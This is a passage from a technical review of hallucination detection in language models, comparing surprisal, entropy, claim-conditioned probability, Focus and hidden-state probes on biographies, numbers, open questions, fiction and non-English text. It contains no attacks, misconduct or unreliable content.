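The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns convert them into the number of flags in an average biography, which has 18 hallucinated entities and 102 that are not hallucinated.

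| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Errors flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (surprisal) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 13 | 61 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 15 | 78 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 18 | 102 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 | 26 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 12 | 19 |

Surprisal is barely better than picking entities at random, which would have a precision of 0.15. Focus does much better, but more than half of its flags are false alarms.

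The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of score. Across all 17 models, the AUROC of surprisal ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 and that of Focus from 0.74 to 0.79. With Focus, Llama 3 70B was no better than Llama 3 8B. One of the smallest models, phi-2, did best with the other four scores.

All five methods did worst on the biographies with the fewest errors, scoring an F1 of around 0.2 where under 10 percent of entities were hallucinated. This matters for current models, which make fewer mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2023. If 3 percent of entities were hallucinated and Focus kept the same recall and false positive rate, about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

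Surprisal may have performed poorly partly because none of the 17 models wrote the text. Fadeeva and colleagues had earlier objected to using proxy models this way.

Focus also loses most of its lead on other kinds of text. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared methods for scoring whole answers on twelve tasks, including summaries, translations and questions. Focus averaged 0.392, perplexity 0.385 and CCP 0.332, where higher is better. CCP and the plain probability of the whole answer did especially badly on a set of medical questions, scoring 0.028 and 0.004. Both methods multiply together a value for each word, so longer answers tend to look more doubtful, which may explain the low scores.

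### Why claim-conditioned probability flagged everything

CCP had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.15, which means that its best threshold flagged every entity. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2 × 0.15 × 1 / 1.15, or 0.26, and in 16 of the 17 models no stricter threshold did better. Surprisal's F1 was also low, at 0.29.

CCP is more informative than this suggests. Yeh and colleagues also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a method for ranking true errors at the top. With Llama 3 8B, CCP scored 0.25 and surprisal scored 0.17. This pattern would arise if CCP gave high scores to a small group of entities, many of them false, and nearly the same low score to all the rest. A threshold could then either flag only the small group and miss most errors, or flag everything.

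The exception, phi-2, fits this explanation. Its best threshold caught 27 percent of the errors with a precision of 0.26. If all the entities it did not flag had tied scores, these two figures would imply an AUROC of 0.57, which is what Yeh and colleagues measured.

Many scores will be tied if the entailment model finds no contradictions, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then equal and CCP is 1. Fadeeva and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the entailment model the whole sentence up to the chosen word, instead of the usual input, which is only the words of the claim in question. The shared context then affected the model's output more than the word that differed, and the model returned "entailment" too often. The AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59, about the same as for plain probability.

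Yeh and colleagues gave their entailment model the preceding context, so they probably ran into the same problem. Their formula also replaces single tokens instead of whole words, and it treats function words like any others, which lowered performance by another 0.03 in the earlier tests. HalluEntity is therefore good evidence that CCP is fragile, but weaker evidence against the original claim-level version.

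### Names and numbers are wrong more often

Names and numbers are false more often than other words, so a monitor that flags them too readily is partly justified. Yeh and colleagues counted how many words of each type fell inside hallucinated entities.

| Type of word | Share of all words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
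| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |

The suspicion is partly justified, because a score that is high on every proper noun and low on every preposition will do better than chance even if it can't tell a true name from a false one. These shares imply an AUROC of roughly 0.63 on single words for a detector that flags every noun, name and number without using any probabilities. Surprisal scored only 0.57 in the main results, though the comparison is loose because those figures are for entities, not words.

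Focus gives a score of zero to everything that isn't a keyword, and the labeling rules count neutral words as correct by definition, so some of Focus's lead must come from this filter. On named entities, it missed few errors but raised many false alarms. In one biography, it highlighted "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*, though both were correct. On verbs and adverbs, it raised few false alarms but missed many errors.

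About two thirds of the proper nouns are right, and a useful monitor has to pick out the other third. Type alone can't do that, and token probability does it poorly. One reason, as Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues explain in *Hallu Entity* (2025), the journal version of the study, is that a list can come in any order. After "appearing in films such as", several titles would be equally correct, so each has a low probability. (Some numbers have a similar excuse, when any of several values would be acceptable.)

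The type of word is also a rough guide to the risk of hallucination. Names of people were hallucinated only 13.4 percent of the time, probably because the prompt supplied the most frequent name. Hallucinations were also more common late in a sentence, affecting 36 percent of the last six words but only 9 percent of the first six. Surprisal tends to fall over the same span, since a sentence can begin in many ways and becomes more predictable as it goes on. It therefore raised more false alarms at the start of sentences and missed more errors at the end. Focus carries doubt from earlier words to later ones, so it missed fewer of the late errors but also flagged more of the correct entities there.

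### Where in a name the doubt appears

Surprisal is also uneven within a single false statement. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied answers that Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 chat models wrote from supplied documents. Annotators had marked the passages in these answers that the documents didn't support, about 1,400 to 2,000 per model, with a median length of six to eight tokens. Snel and Oh compared the tokens at each position in these passages with tokens outside them.

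Entropy and surprisal had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token of a passage, but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. Once the model has begun a false name, it assigns the remaining tokens about as much probability as it would for a true one. The first-token AUROC varied widely between responses, so 0.8 is not a reliable estimate for any particular answer.

Some of that 0.8 may have nothing to do with falsehood, because the first token of a true name also tends to have higher surprisal than the rest. Snel and Oh compared first false tokens with all sound tokens, including function words and the endings of true names. They looked at how sound tokens vary by position in the response, but not by position within a name. Comparing the first tokens of false names with those of true names would be a stricter test and would probably give a lower AUROC.

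The finding affects how to score names of several tokens. Suppose a false name has token surprisals of 4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and a true name has surprisals of 1.5 and 1.1. The false name averages 1.1 bits and the true one 1.3, so the averaging in HalluEntity would rank the true name as more doubtful. Taking the highest value in each name instead gives 4 bits for the false name and 1.5 for the true one. Fadeeva and colleagues likewise found in preliminary tests that the highest token entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than the average.

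Using the highest value also makes false flags more likely for longer names, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If each token of a true name had a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, independently of the others, a monitor would flag 10 percent of two-token names and 34 percent of eight-token names. The effect is usually smaller than this because later tokens are more predictable, but it still causes more false flags for rare names, which tend to split into more tokens.

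The doubtful token can also come later in a name or number. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. A model can give "20" a high probability while splitting the rest of its prediction among several years. The doubtful token is the one where the possible answers first differ. For Lviv and Kraków that is the first token, for 2002 and 2003 the last, and for Adam Smith and Adam Levine the surname. A monitor that reads only the first token of each name or number would miss the doubt in the last two cases.

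### Probes that read hidden states in real time

Obeso and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a classifier. It reads the model's hidden state at each token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity:

p(token) = σ(w · hidden state + b)

Here σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. This linear probe leaves the model unchanged and adds almost no computation, so it can flag a name as the model writes it. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that can slightly change what the model writes.

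Training the probe requires long answers with a label for every name, date and citation. Obeso and colleagues generated answers to thousands of prompts about history, science, law and other subjects, and had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity. They labeled an entity as hallucinated if the search contradicted it or found too little evidence. Because annotated passages are often longer than the error, they gradually shifted the training from using every token's score to using only the highest score in each entity. The probe can then learn which token in "born in 2002" matters.

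The table shows AUROC scores for two Llama models, each judged on its own text. LongFact has long factual answers, HealthBench has long medical answers that were not part of the training, and TriviaQA has short answers. For every method except semantic entropy, an entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

| Method | LongFact 8B | LongFact 70B | HealthBench 8B | HealthBench 70B | TriviaQA 8B | TriviaQA 70B |
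|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the token | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In long answers, probes detect hallucinated entities much better than perplexity does. On LongFact, with thresholds set to flag 10 percent of the correct entities, the LoRA probe for the 70-billion-parameter model detected 72 percent of the hallucinated ones, the linear probe 65 percent and perplexity 30 percent. At these rates, in a biography like those in HalluEntity, with 18 errors among 120 entities, the LoRA probe would detect about 13 errors and perplexity about 5, each with about 10 false alarms.

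The advantage is smaller on short answers, where plain entropy beat the linear probe for the 8-billion-parameter model. Much of the difficulty with token scores therefore seems to come from long text, where a low probability is more likely to reflect a choice of what to mention next.

Token probability also does better here than in HalluEntity, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact compared with 0.57. The task is harder in one respect, because nearly all the items are names, dates and similar details, without pronouns and prepositions as easy cases. It could have helped that the models scored their own text, or that each item was scored by its highest token instead of the average. HalluEntity's result probably understates how well raw surprisal works when a monitor can read the probabilities of the model that wrote the text.

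The probes' scores call for some caution because the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of automatic labels. A person agreed with Claude's labels on 84 percent of 50 entities. In a separate check, the labeling caught 81 percent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. Counting "too little evidence" as a hallucination is a particular problem for obscure names. A real person who hardly appears on the web could be labeled as invented, and a probe trained on such labels could learn to distrust rare names whether or not they are correct.

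Probes also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Obeso and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect general signs of factuality. It also means that the probes don't depend on the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. They may partly use knowledge stored in the model reading the text, and partly recognize the kinds of detail that are often false, as the table of word types suggests. Probes in larger models did better, which supports the idea that stored knowledge plays a part.

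Other researchers are also moving from formulas to trained detectors. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* describes small modules that use a model's internal signals to detect false claims without changing what the model writes. A team that includes Fadeeva developed the modules, which also worked on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider their probes reliable enough for practical use. In one test, the program stopped an answer and substituted "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

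Scoring names also misses errors in the relations between them. For example, a biography might name a real actress and a real film but wrongly place her in it. Some labels covered a whole phrase instead of a name to capture such errors, but the probes were not designed to find them.

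## Numbers, open choices and creative wording

Someone who knows all about a fair die should still give each face a probability of only 1/6, so every roll has a surprisal of about 2.6 bits even though the person lacks no knowledge. Someone asked to name any city should also have many candidates in mind, and a novelist may choose a sentence because nobody would expect it. In all three cases the spread of probability is legitimate, and an ideal monitor would ignore it. Real models, however, often spread their probability much less than a well-informed speaker would.

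### Random outcomes

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' probabilities match the odds that a text describes. In one prompt, somebody reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability that the next word is "red" should be 99/197, or 50.3 percent. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7 percent.

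The study tested twelve models, all now old, on about 200,000 prompts. These included prompts about marbles, short stories with similar odds, and requests for a number from a range. On the marble prompts, a rule that always gives 70 percent to the more numerous color had an average distance of 0.15 from the correct probabilities, where 0 is perfect. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30, slightly worse than random probabilities between about 27 and 73 percent, which scored 0.27.

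Instruction tuning moved probability onto the valid options (from 54 to 100 percent for Gemma 2 27B on the marble prompts), but it also concentrated that probability on one of them. The tuned models' entropy on these prompts averaged 47 percent of the correct value. Which option got the most probability often depended on irrelevant details. When a prompt mentioned purple marbles first and white ones second, GPT-4o mini gave purple the higher probability for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it tended to give the more numerous color the higher probability.

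GPT-4o gives "red" a probability of 99.7 percent, so the word's surprisal is 0.004 bits instead of the correct 0.99. This overconfidence prevents a false alarm when a monitor checks GPT-4o's own text. It causes false alarms when the monitor uses GPT-4o's probabilities to check text from someone else, such as a report that the marble was blue. The marble is blue almost half the time, but GPT-4o's probability for "blue" can be at most 0.3 percent, which is a surprisal of more than 8 bits.

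In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) checked separately whether a model's answer was valid and whether its probability was correct. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts, such as requests to flip a coin or pick a card. A second version of each prompt added a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every answer was valid, but the probabilities were far too high. The table shows the average probability that GPT-4.1 gave to its answers.

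| Prompt | Correct probability | Plain prompt | Prompt that specifies chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.20 |

Both models answered "heads" and "4" every time, although they could state the correct odds in conversation. The study is small, with five samples per prompt, and some of the DeepSeek figures are inconsistent. DeepSeek's average probability for "4" on the plain prompt was about 0.3, which would produce five fours in a row less than 1 percent of the time. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar failure in models as recent as Gemini 3.0 Pro, which understand the distribution they are asked to sample from but don't follow it.

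### How digits divide a number's probability

A number's surprisal also depends on how the model splits it into tokens. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which is 17 tokens for a model that reads one digit at a time, such as Mistral 7B or Gemma 2, but only 7 for a model with multi-digit tokens, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

Suppose that two models give each year from 1920 to 1929 a one-in-ten chance of being someone's birth year. One splits 1921 into four single digits. The first three have a surprisal of 0 bits and the last has 3.3 bits, for an average of 0.8 bits per token. The other splits it into "192" and "1", for an average of 1.7. A threshold of 1 bit on the average would flag only the second model's answer, although both models give 1921 the same probability.

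Taking the highest token surprisal solves this case but not all others, because the highest value can depend on how the tokenizer splits a number. If a model assigns equal probability to every value from 00 to 99, the surprisal is 3.3 bits per token when each digit is a separate token and 6.6 bits when both digits form one token. The total is 6.6 bits in both cases.

Calculating the total takes care, because one number can be the beginning of another. If a model has a 0.6 probability of starting its answer with "2" and then continues with "3" nine times out of ten, the probability of 23 is 0.54 and that of 2 is at most 0.06. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) counts "2" as an answer only if the model stops there. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) also multiplies by the probability of stopping, and adds up the probabilities of the different token sequences that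 can spell the same number, such as "17" as one token or as "1" and "7".

The leading digit reveals only part of a model's preferences among numbers. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes interventions that shifted a model's choice among thirty acceptable numbers. Knowing exactly how the leading digits shifted would explain at most 41 percent of the change. The rest was in the choice between numbers with the same first digit, such as 11 and 19.

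### Rounded numbers and unknown dates

A language model sometimes spreads probability over several numbers because the same quantity can be written more or less precisely. The table gives invented probabilities for the length of a river that is 1,047 kilometers long and for a person's year of birth.

| Probability | River length | Year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,047 km | 1921 |
| 0.35 | 1,050 km | 1922 |
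| 0.25 | 1,000 km | 1920 |

Both columns have an entropy of 1.56 bits. All three lengths are correct, rounded to the nearest one, ten or hundred kilometers, so choosing among them is like choosing a wording. At most one of the years can be right, so the spread over years reflects uncertainty about which one is correct.

Grouping by meaning would put the three lengths in separate groups, just as it separates "1969" from "July 1969". An entailment model might even classify the lengths as contradictory.

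A better approach would treat each number as a range. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) does this for training data, by training a model to assign probability to the whole set of values compatible with a rounded figure. A monitor could likewise check whether the candidate ranges overlap. Here "1,050" would cover 1,045 to 1,055, and "1,000" would cover 950 to 1,050. Both ranges include 1,047.

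This test has two weaknesses. A written number doesn't show whether or how much somebody rounded it, so 1,050 might be exact. Also, a model that hasn't learned the length may output a round number because it is a safe guess. A range of 950 to 1,050 fits so many lengths that merging it with the others could hide real doubt. Ignoring doubt about numbers altogether would be worse, since numbers were the most frequently hallucinated type of word in the HalluEntity biographies.

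### Requests with many good answers

If a question has N equally good answers and a model has learned them all, it should assign each a probability of 1/N, which gives a surprisal of log₂ N bits. Naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War then has a surprisal of 1 bit, and naming one of 32 desert animals has a surprisal of 5 bits. The surprisal grows with the number of correct answers, even though the question gets easier.

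Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this harms error detection. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1, using the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

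| Score | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 scores performed worse when several answers were correct. Semantic entropy worsened as much as plain probability did, so grouping answers by meaning did not reduce the drop. Semantic density, which also compares sampled answers by meaning, worsened even more.

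The single-answer questions also contain extra clues that rule out the alternatives. But the models were about equally accurate on both versions, and the scores suggest that the number of answers caused the difference in uncertainty. In Gemma 3 12B, correct answers to the open questions looked more uncertain than correct answers to the single-answer ones, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers.

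Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, so they appeared more certain than when they answered clear questions incorrectly. A low score can therefore mean that the model missed a legitimate reason for doubt.

### Writers and models

Fiction has no list of right answers. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compares story continuations by 28 models with human writing from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. At each point in a story, a model received the preceding text and generated a continuation with as many tokens as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored both its continuation and the author's sentence.

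Sui used average surprisal and perplexity, along with a form of PMI that measures how much the story so far helps to predict the sentence:

PMI = average of [log P(token | story, sentence so far) − log P(token | sentence so far)]

A fourth measure, conditional PMI, subtracts the second kind of surprisal only at tokens that are hard to predict.

The authors' sentences had 2.0 to 3.9 times the surprisal and 2.8 to 8.8 times the perplexity of the models' sentences. The authors' sentences also had a PMI 2.1 to 3.8 bits per token lower, so they followed less closely from the story. The differences in conditional PMI were positive for some models and negative for others.

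Instruction tuning usually widened the gap in surprisal between the authors' text and the model's own text. Before tuning, the authors' text had 2.1 to 2.3 times the surprisal of the model's. On *New Yorker* stories, tuning raised this ratio from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B but hardly changed it for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. The tuned models' own text generally became more predictable, which explains only part of the wider gap. In OLMo 2 7B, the gap grew from about 1.9 to 2.6 bits per token, while the surprisal of the model's own text fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 bits, so most of the change must come from higher surprisal on the authors' sentences.

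### When a model scores its own writing

Having the same model write and score inflates the gap. The average surprisal of text that a model samples from its own probabilities is simply the model's entropy. For the authors, it is

average surprisal = entropy of the authors' choices + divergence between authors and model

The second term is present even if the authors' choices are no more varied than the model's. Suppose a model chooses word A with probability 0.9 and word B with probability 0.1, and an author does the reverse. Both sets of choices have an entropy of 0.47 bits. But the author's words have an average surprisal of 3.0 bits under the model's probabilities, more than six times the average for the model's own words.

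To check for this effect, Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score the *New Yorker* sentences and the continuations from four other models. The table compares the two ways of scoring. The PMI columns show the PMI of the *New Yorker* sentences minus that of the model's continuations, in bits per token.

| Writing model | Surprisal ratio, own scores | Surprisal ratio, Llama's scores | PMI gap, own scores | PMI gap, Llama's scores |
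|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

The surprisal gap almost disappears. Sui relies mainly on PMI, arguing that subtracting the second term cancels a model's advantage in scoring its own text. But the PMI gap also shrinks to between a fifth and a third of its size. This makes sense because the model draws its continuation from its predictions *given* the story, so most of the advantage is in the first term and does not cancel. Llama's scores aren't neutral either, since it may assign lower surprisal to other models' prose than to an author's.

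The evidence therefore supports a modest difference between authors and models, not a factor of two to four. The gap in raw surprisal also isn't specific to creative writing. In a separate comparison of eight tuned models, each scoring its own text, people's writing had 3.1 times the surprisal of the models' writing for both stories and student essays, and 3.3 times for news.

### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

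An original phrase and a nonsensical one can both be very improbable. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, tested whether surprisal still distinguishes sense from nonsense at such low probabilities. They wrote 70 beginnings of event descriptions, each with four kinds of ending, and asked people to label the events and rate how likely they were.

| | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
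|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling a drink using ... | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| Washing your hair with ... | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |
| Labels that matched the intended kind | 96% | 55% | 63% | 83% |
| Average likelihood rating, 0 to 100 | 92.2 | 45.6 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible endings from inconceivable ones, although they rated both as about equally unlikely. In all five neural models tested, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal rose from each of the four kinds of ending to the next. Rarity can't explain the rise from impossible to inconceivable endings, because the inconceivable ones were more frequent in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. The differences remained after a statistical correction for frequency, and a model based only on counts of word sequences in that corpus could not separate the four kinds. Surprisal therefore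 reflected more than rarity on this test, whereas in the metaphor study word frequency predicted novelty better than surprisal did.

But surprisal also depends on how well a word fits the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" with the same sentence ending in "medication". The first is unusual but possible, and the second is impossible, though "medication" fits the topic better. On pairs like this, every model tested gave the possible sentence the higher probability half the time or less, in both English and Mandarin. Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters did not rise above chance at any stage of training. The models did better when the possible word was common and worse when the impossible word was common.

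The two results are compatible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not control for topic, and a freezer has more to do with baking a cake than a sigh does, so some of their ordering may come from such associations. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues studied only one kind of impossibility, in which an object does something only a living being can do. Surprisal separates sensible sentences from nonsensical ones on average, but it is unreliable for a single sentence, especially a sensible one with an unexpected word.

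### Excusing open choices without excusing guesses

Suppose two models are asked to name a Shakespeare play. One splits its probability equally among *Hamlet*, *Macbeth*, *Othello* and *King Lear*. The other splits it equally among *Hamlet*, *Volpone*, *Doctor Faustus* and *The Duchess of Malfi*, of which only *Hamlet* is by Shakespeare. Each play counts as a separate meaning, so both models have a semantic entropy of 2 bits. A monitor that flags this entropy to catch the second model's errors also raises a false alarm on the first model. Exempting open questions removes the false alarm but misses the errors.

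The first model gives right answers a total probability of 1, while the second gives them 0.25. This total is a better sign of knowledge than entropy. Goloburda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls but the total probability of all valid answers stays about the same.

To use this total, a monitor needs an estimate of how many answers the question allows and a way to identify which candidates are among them. The estimate should be based on the question, not on how widely the answers vary. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues this for vague questions and estimates their ambiguity from their possible interpretations instead of from the answers. A similar method could estimate whether a question calls for one particular fact or for any example. If it calls for one fact, such as Lem's birthplace, any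 spread over different cities indicates doubt.

A monitor could check which candidates are valid by asking the model about each one separately, for example whether Shakespeare wrote *Volpone*. This may catch some guesses, since models in PHANTOMBENCH accepted far fewer invented terms when asked directly whether the terms existed. But a model that has learned that Shakespeare wrote *Volpone* will confirm it, so the check can't correct errors of this kind. Looking up each candidate could correct them, but would take more resources.

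Random outcomes and fiction need different treatment. When a model is asked to roll a die, any face is a valid answer, so Toney-Wails and Wails suggest scoring whether the answer is valid separately from how close the model's probabilities are to the correct odds. A monitor could ignore surprisal whenever the user has asked for a story, but it would then miss factual errors such as a wrong date for a real battle in a historical novel.

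## False alarms in other languages

Developers often choose one threshold for a monitor and apply it to every language. But the same true statement can have a much higher surprisal in Hindi or Swahili than in English, because the model was trained on less text in those languages and the statement takes more tokens. The monitor may then raise more false alarms in those languages, even if it ranks false statements above true ones as well as it does in English.

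### Why scores differ between languages

A tokenizer has long tokens for strings that are common in its training text and splits everything else into short pieces. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) counted tokens per byte in five languages and found that Bengali and Urdu needed more than English and German. The difference between Bengali and English is even larger per letter, because a Bengali letter takes up three bytes and an English letter takes up one.

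With less training text, a model also spreads its predictions more widely. Datta and colleagues asked models for the capitals of places and measured the entropy of the first token of the answer. Averaged over three models, it was 0.36 in English, 0.50 in German, 1.01 in Hindi, 1.38 in Urdu and 1.47 in Bengali. Part of this increase is justified, because the models also got far more answers wrong in the last three languages. But Llama 8B had about the same entropy in Hindi as in English on capitals, and lower entropy in Hindi on two other sets of questions.

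Foreign names are a further problem because they often have several spellings in another script. Bengali has at least two for Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. A model that knows the capital may split its probability between them, as it might between Lviv and Lwów.

### Totals, averages and highest values

The effect of language on surprisal depends on whether a monitor sums or averages the token values. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared the two methods on responses professionally translated into 22 languages besides English. The table shows the average surprisal of a response in five of the languages, in nats, under a model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

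| Language | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 34.0 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.5 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.5 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.6 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.5 |

The highest total surprisal among the languages is 2.6 times the lowest, while the averages per token are nearly the same. Zhou, Resck and colleagues explain that text in an unfamiliar language has both more surprisal and more tokens, so dividing one by the other cancels the effect. They prefer the total because the content is the same in every language.

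Something probably went wrong in the model or in the calculation of these numbers, though, because an average surprisal of 33 is much worse than guessing at random. A model that spread its probability equally over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would average only 11.8. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 278 tokens per response in Hebrew and 107 in English, which is also a factor of 2.6, so the totals here mostly reflect the number of tokens. A model based on Gemma had much lower totals for the same responses, from 559 to 954, a factor of only 1.7.

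Averaging may not remove the effect of language, and the flat averages are thus only weak evidence that it does. Suppose a true sentence has 10 tokens and 15 bits of surprisal in English, or 1.5 bits per token, and 25 tokens in Hindi. If the average stays the same, the total rises to 37.5 bits, and a threshold on the total may flag the true sentence as false. But if the extra tokens only complete words that the model has already begun, they may be almost certain. The total then stays near 15 bits and the average falls to about 0.6, so a threshold on the average could miss a false Hindi sentence.

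If a monitor uses the highest token value instead, the extra tokens give it more chances to raise a false alarm, as they do with long names. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) warns of this effect in its own results. It uses a trained classifier to label hallucinated tokens. In Icelandic, the classifier labeled 15 percent of tokens as hallucinated even for the best model tested. Some of those labels may be false positives, because the classifier has noisier training data in smaller languages and more tokens to judge for the same content.

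### Detectors in five languages

Datta and colleagues tested whether hallucination detectors get worse along with the models they monitor. They used two Mistral models (7 and 24 billion parameters) and two Llama models (8 and 70 billion) in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of about 2,500 questions, which GPT-4o-mini translated from English, asked for the capital, country or official language of a place. Two more sets, which did not include Urdu, had multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities.

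They compared three kinds of detector:

- A small classifier reads the model's last layer at the first token of the answer, using either the attention outputs or the activations. It needs labeled answers for training.
- SelfCheckGPT measures how closely the wording of an answer matches 20 other sampled answers.
- Semantic entropy uses the same 20 answers.

The table shows the results for capitals, averaged over the four models.

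| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC of the classifier (activations) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Accuracy falls by about two thirds between English and Urdu, while the classifier's AUROC falls by only 0.09. On official languages, the classifier does slightly better in Urdu (0.86) than in English (0.83). Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors are fairly robust, and suggest this is because a detector chooses between only two labels, while the model chooses among thousands of tokens.

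The comparison makes the detectors look better than they are, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. On capitals, semantic entropy's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.21 in English to 0.09 in Urdu, a loss of more than half. On the humanities questions, the classifier's lead shrinks from 0.29 in English to 0.12 in Bengali.

Spelling also affects the grading. The program counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer exactly as spelled. A person checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers about capitals in each language and disagreed with the program on 18 to 20 percent of them in every language other than English. Most of these were right answers in another spelling. The model's measured accuracy on Bengali capitals was 37 percent, so its real accuracy could be as high as about 55 percent. If a detector flagged one of these misgraded answers because its spelling was improbable,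 the study would have counted a false alarm as a success.

Classifiers trained only on English did poorly in the other languages. The table gives the average AUROC on capitals for the classifier that uses attention outputs.

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
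| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary score. In English, hallucinations score around −5 and correct answers around 5. In Urdu, hallucinations score around 10 and correct answers around −10. The score separates the two groups almost perfectly in each language, but a threshold learned in English would get nearly every Urdu answer wrong. The real failure is less extreme, but a better threshold wouldn't fix it. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a fall to 0.52 means the English classifier ranks Urdu answers barely better than chance.

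### Same AUROC, more false alarms

A detector can also rank statements equally well in two languages and still raise far more false alarms in one of them. Suppose that true statements score 2.0 on average in language A and 3.0 in language B, that false statements score 2 points higher on average in both, and that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.64 flags 5 percent of true statements in language A but 26 percent in language B, where it is only 0.64 standard deviations above their average score. The last row of the table assumes that one statement in ten is false.

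| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| True statements flagged | 5% | 26% |
| False statements flagged | 64% | 91% |
| Flags that are correct | 59% | 28% |

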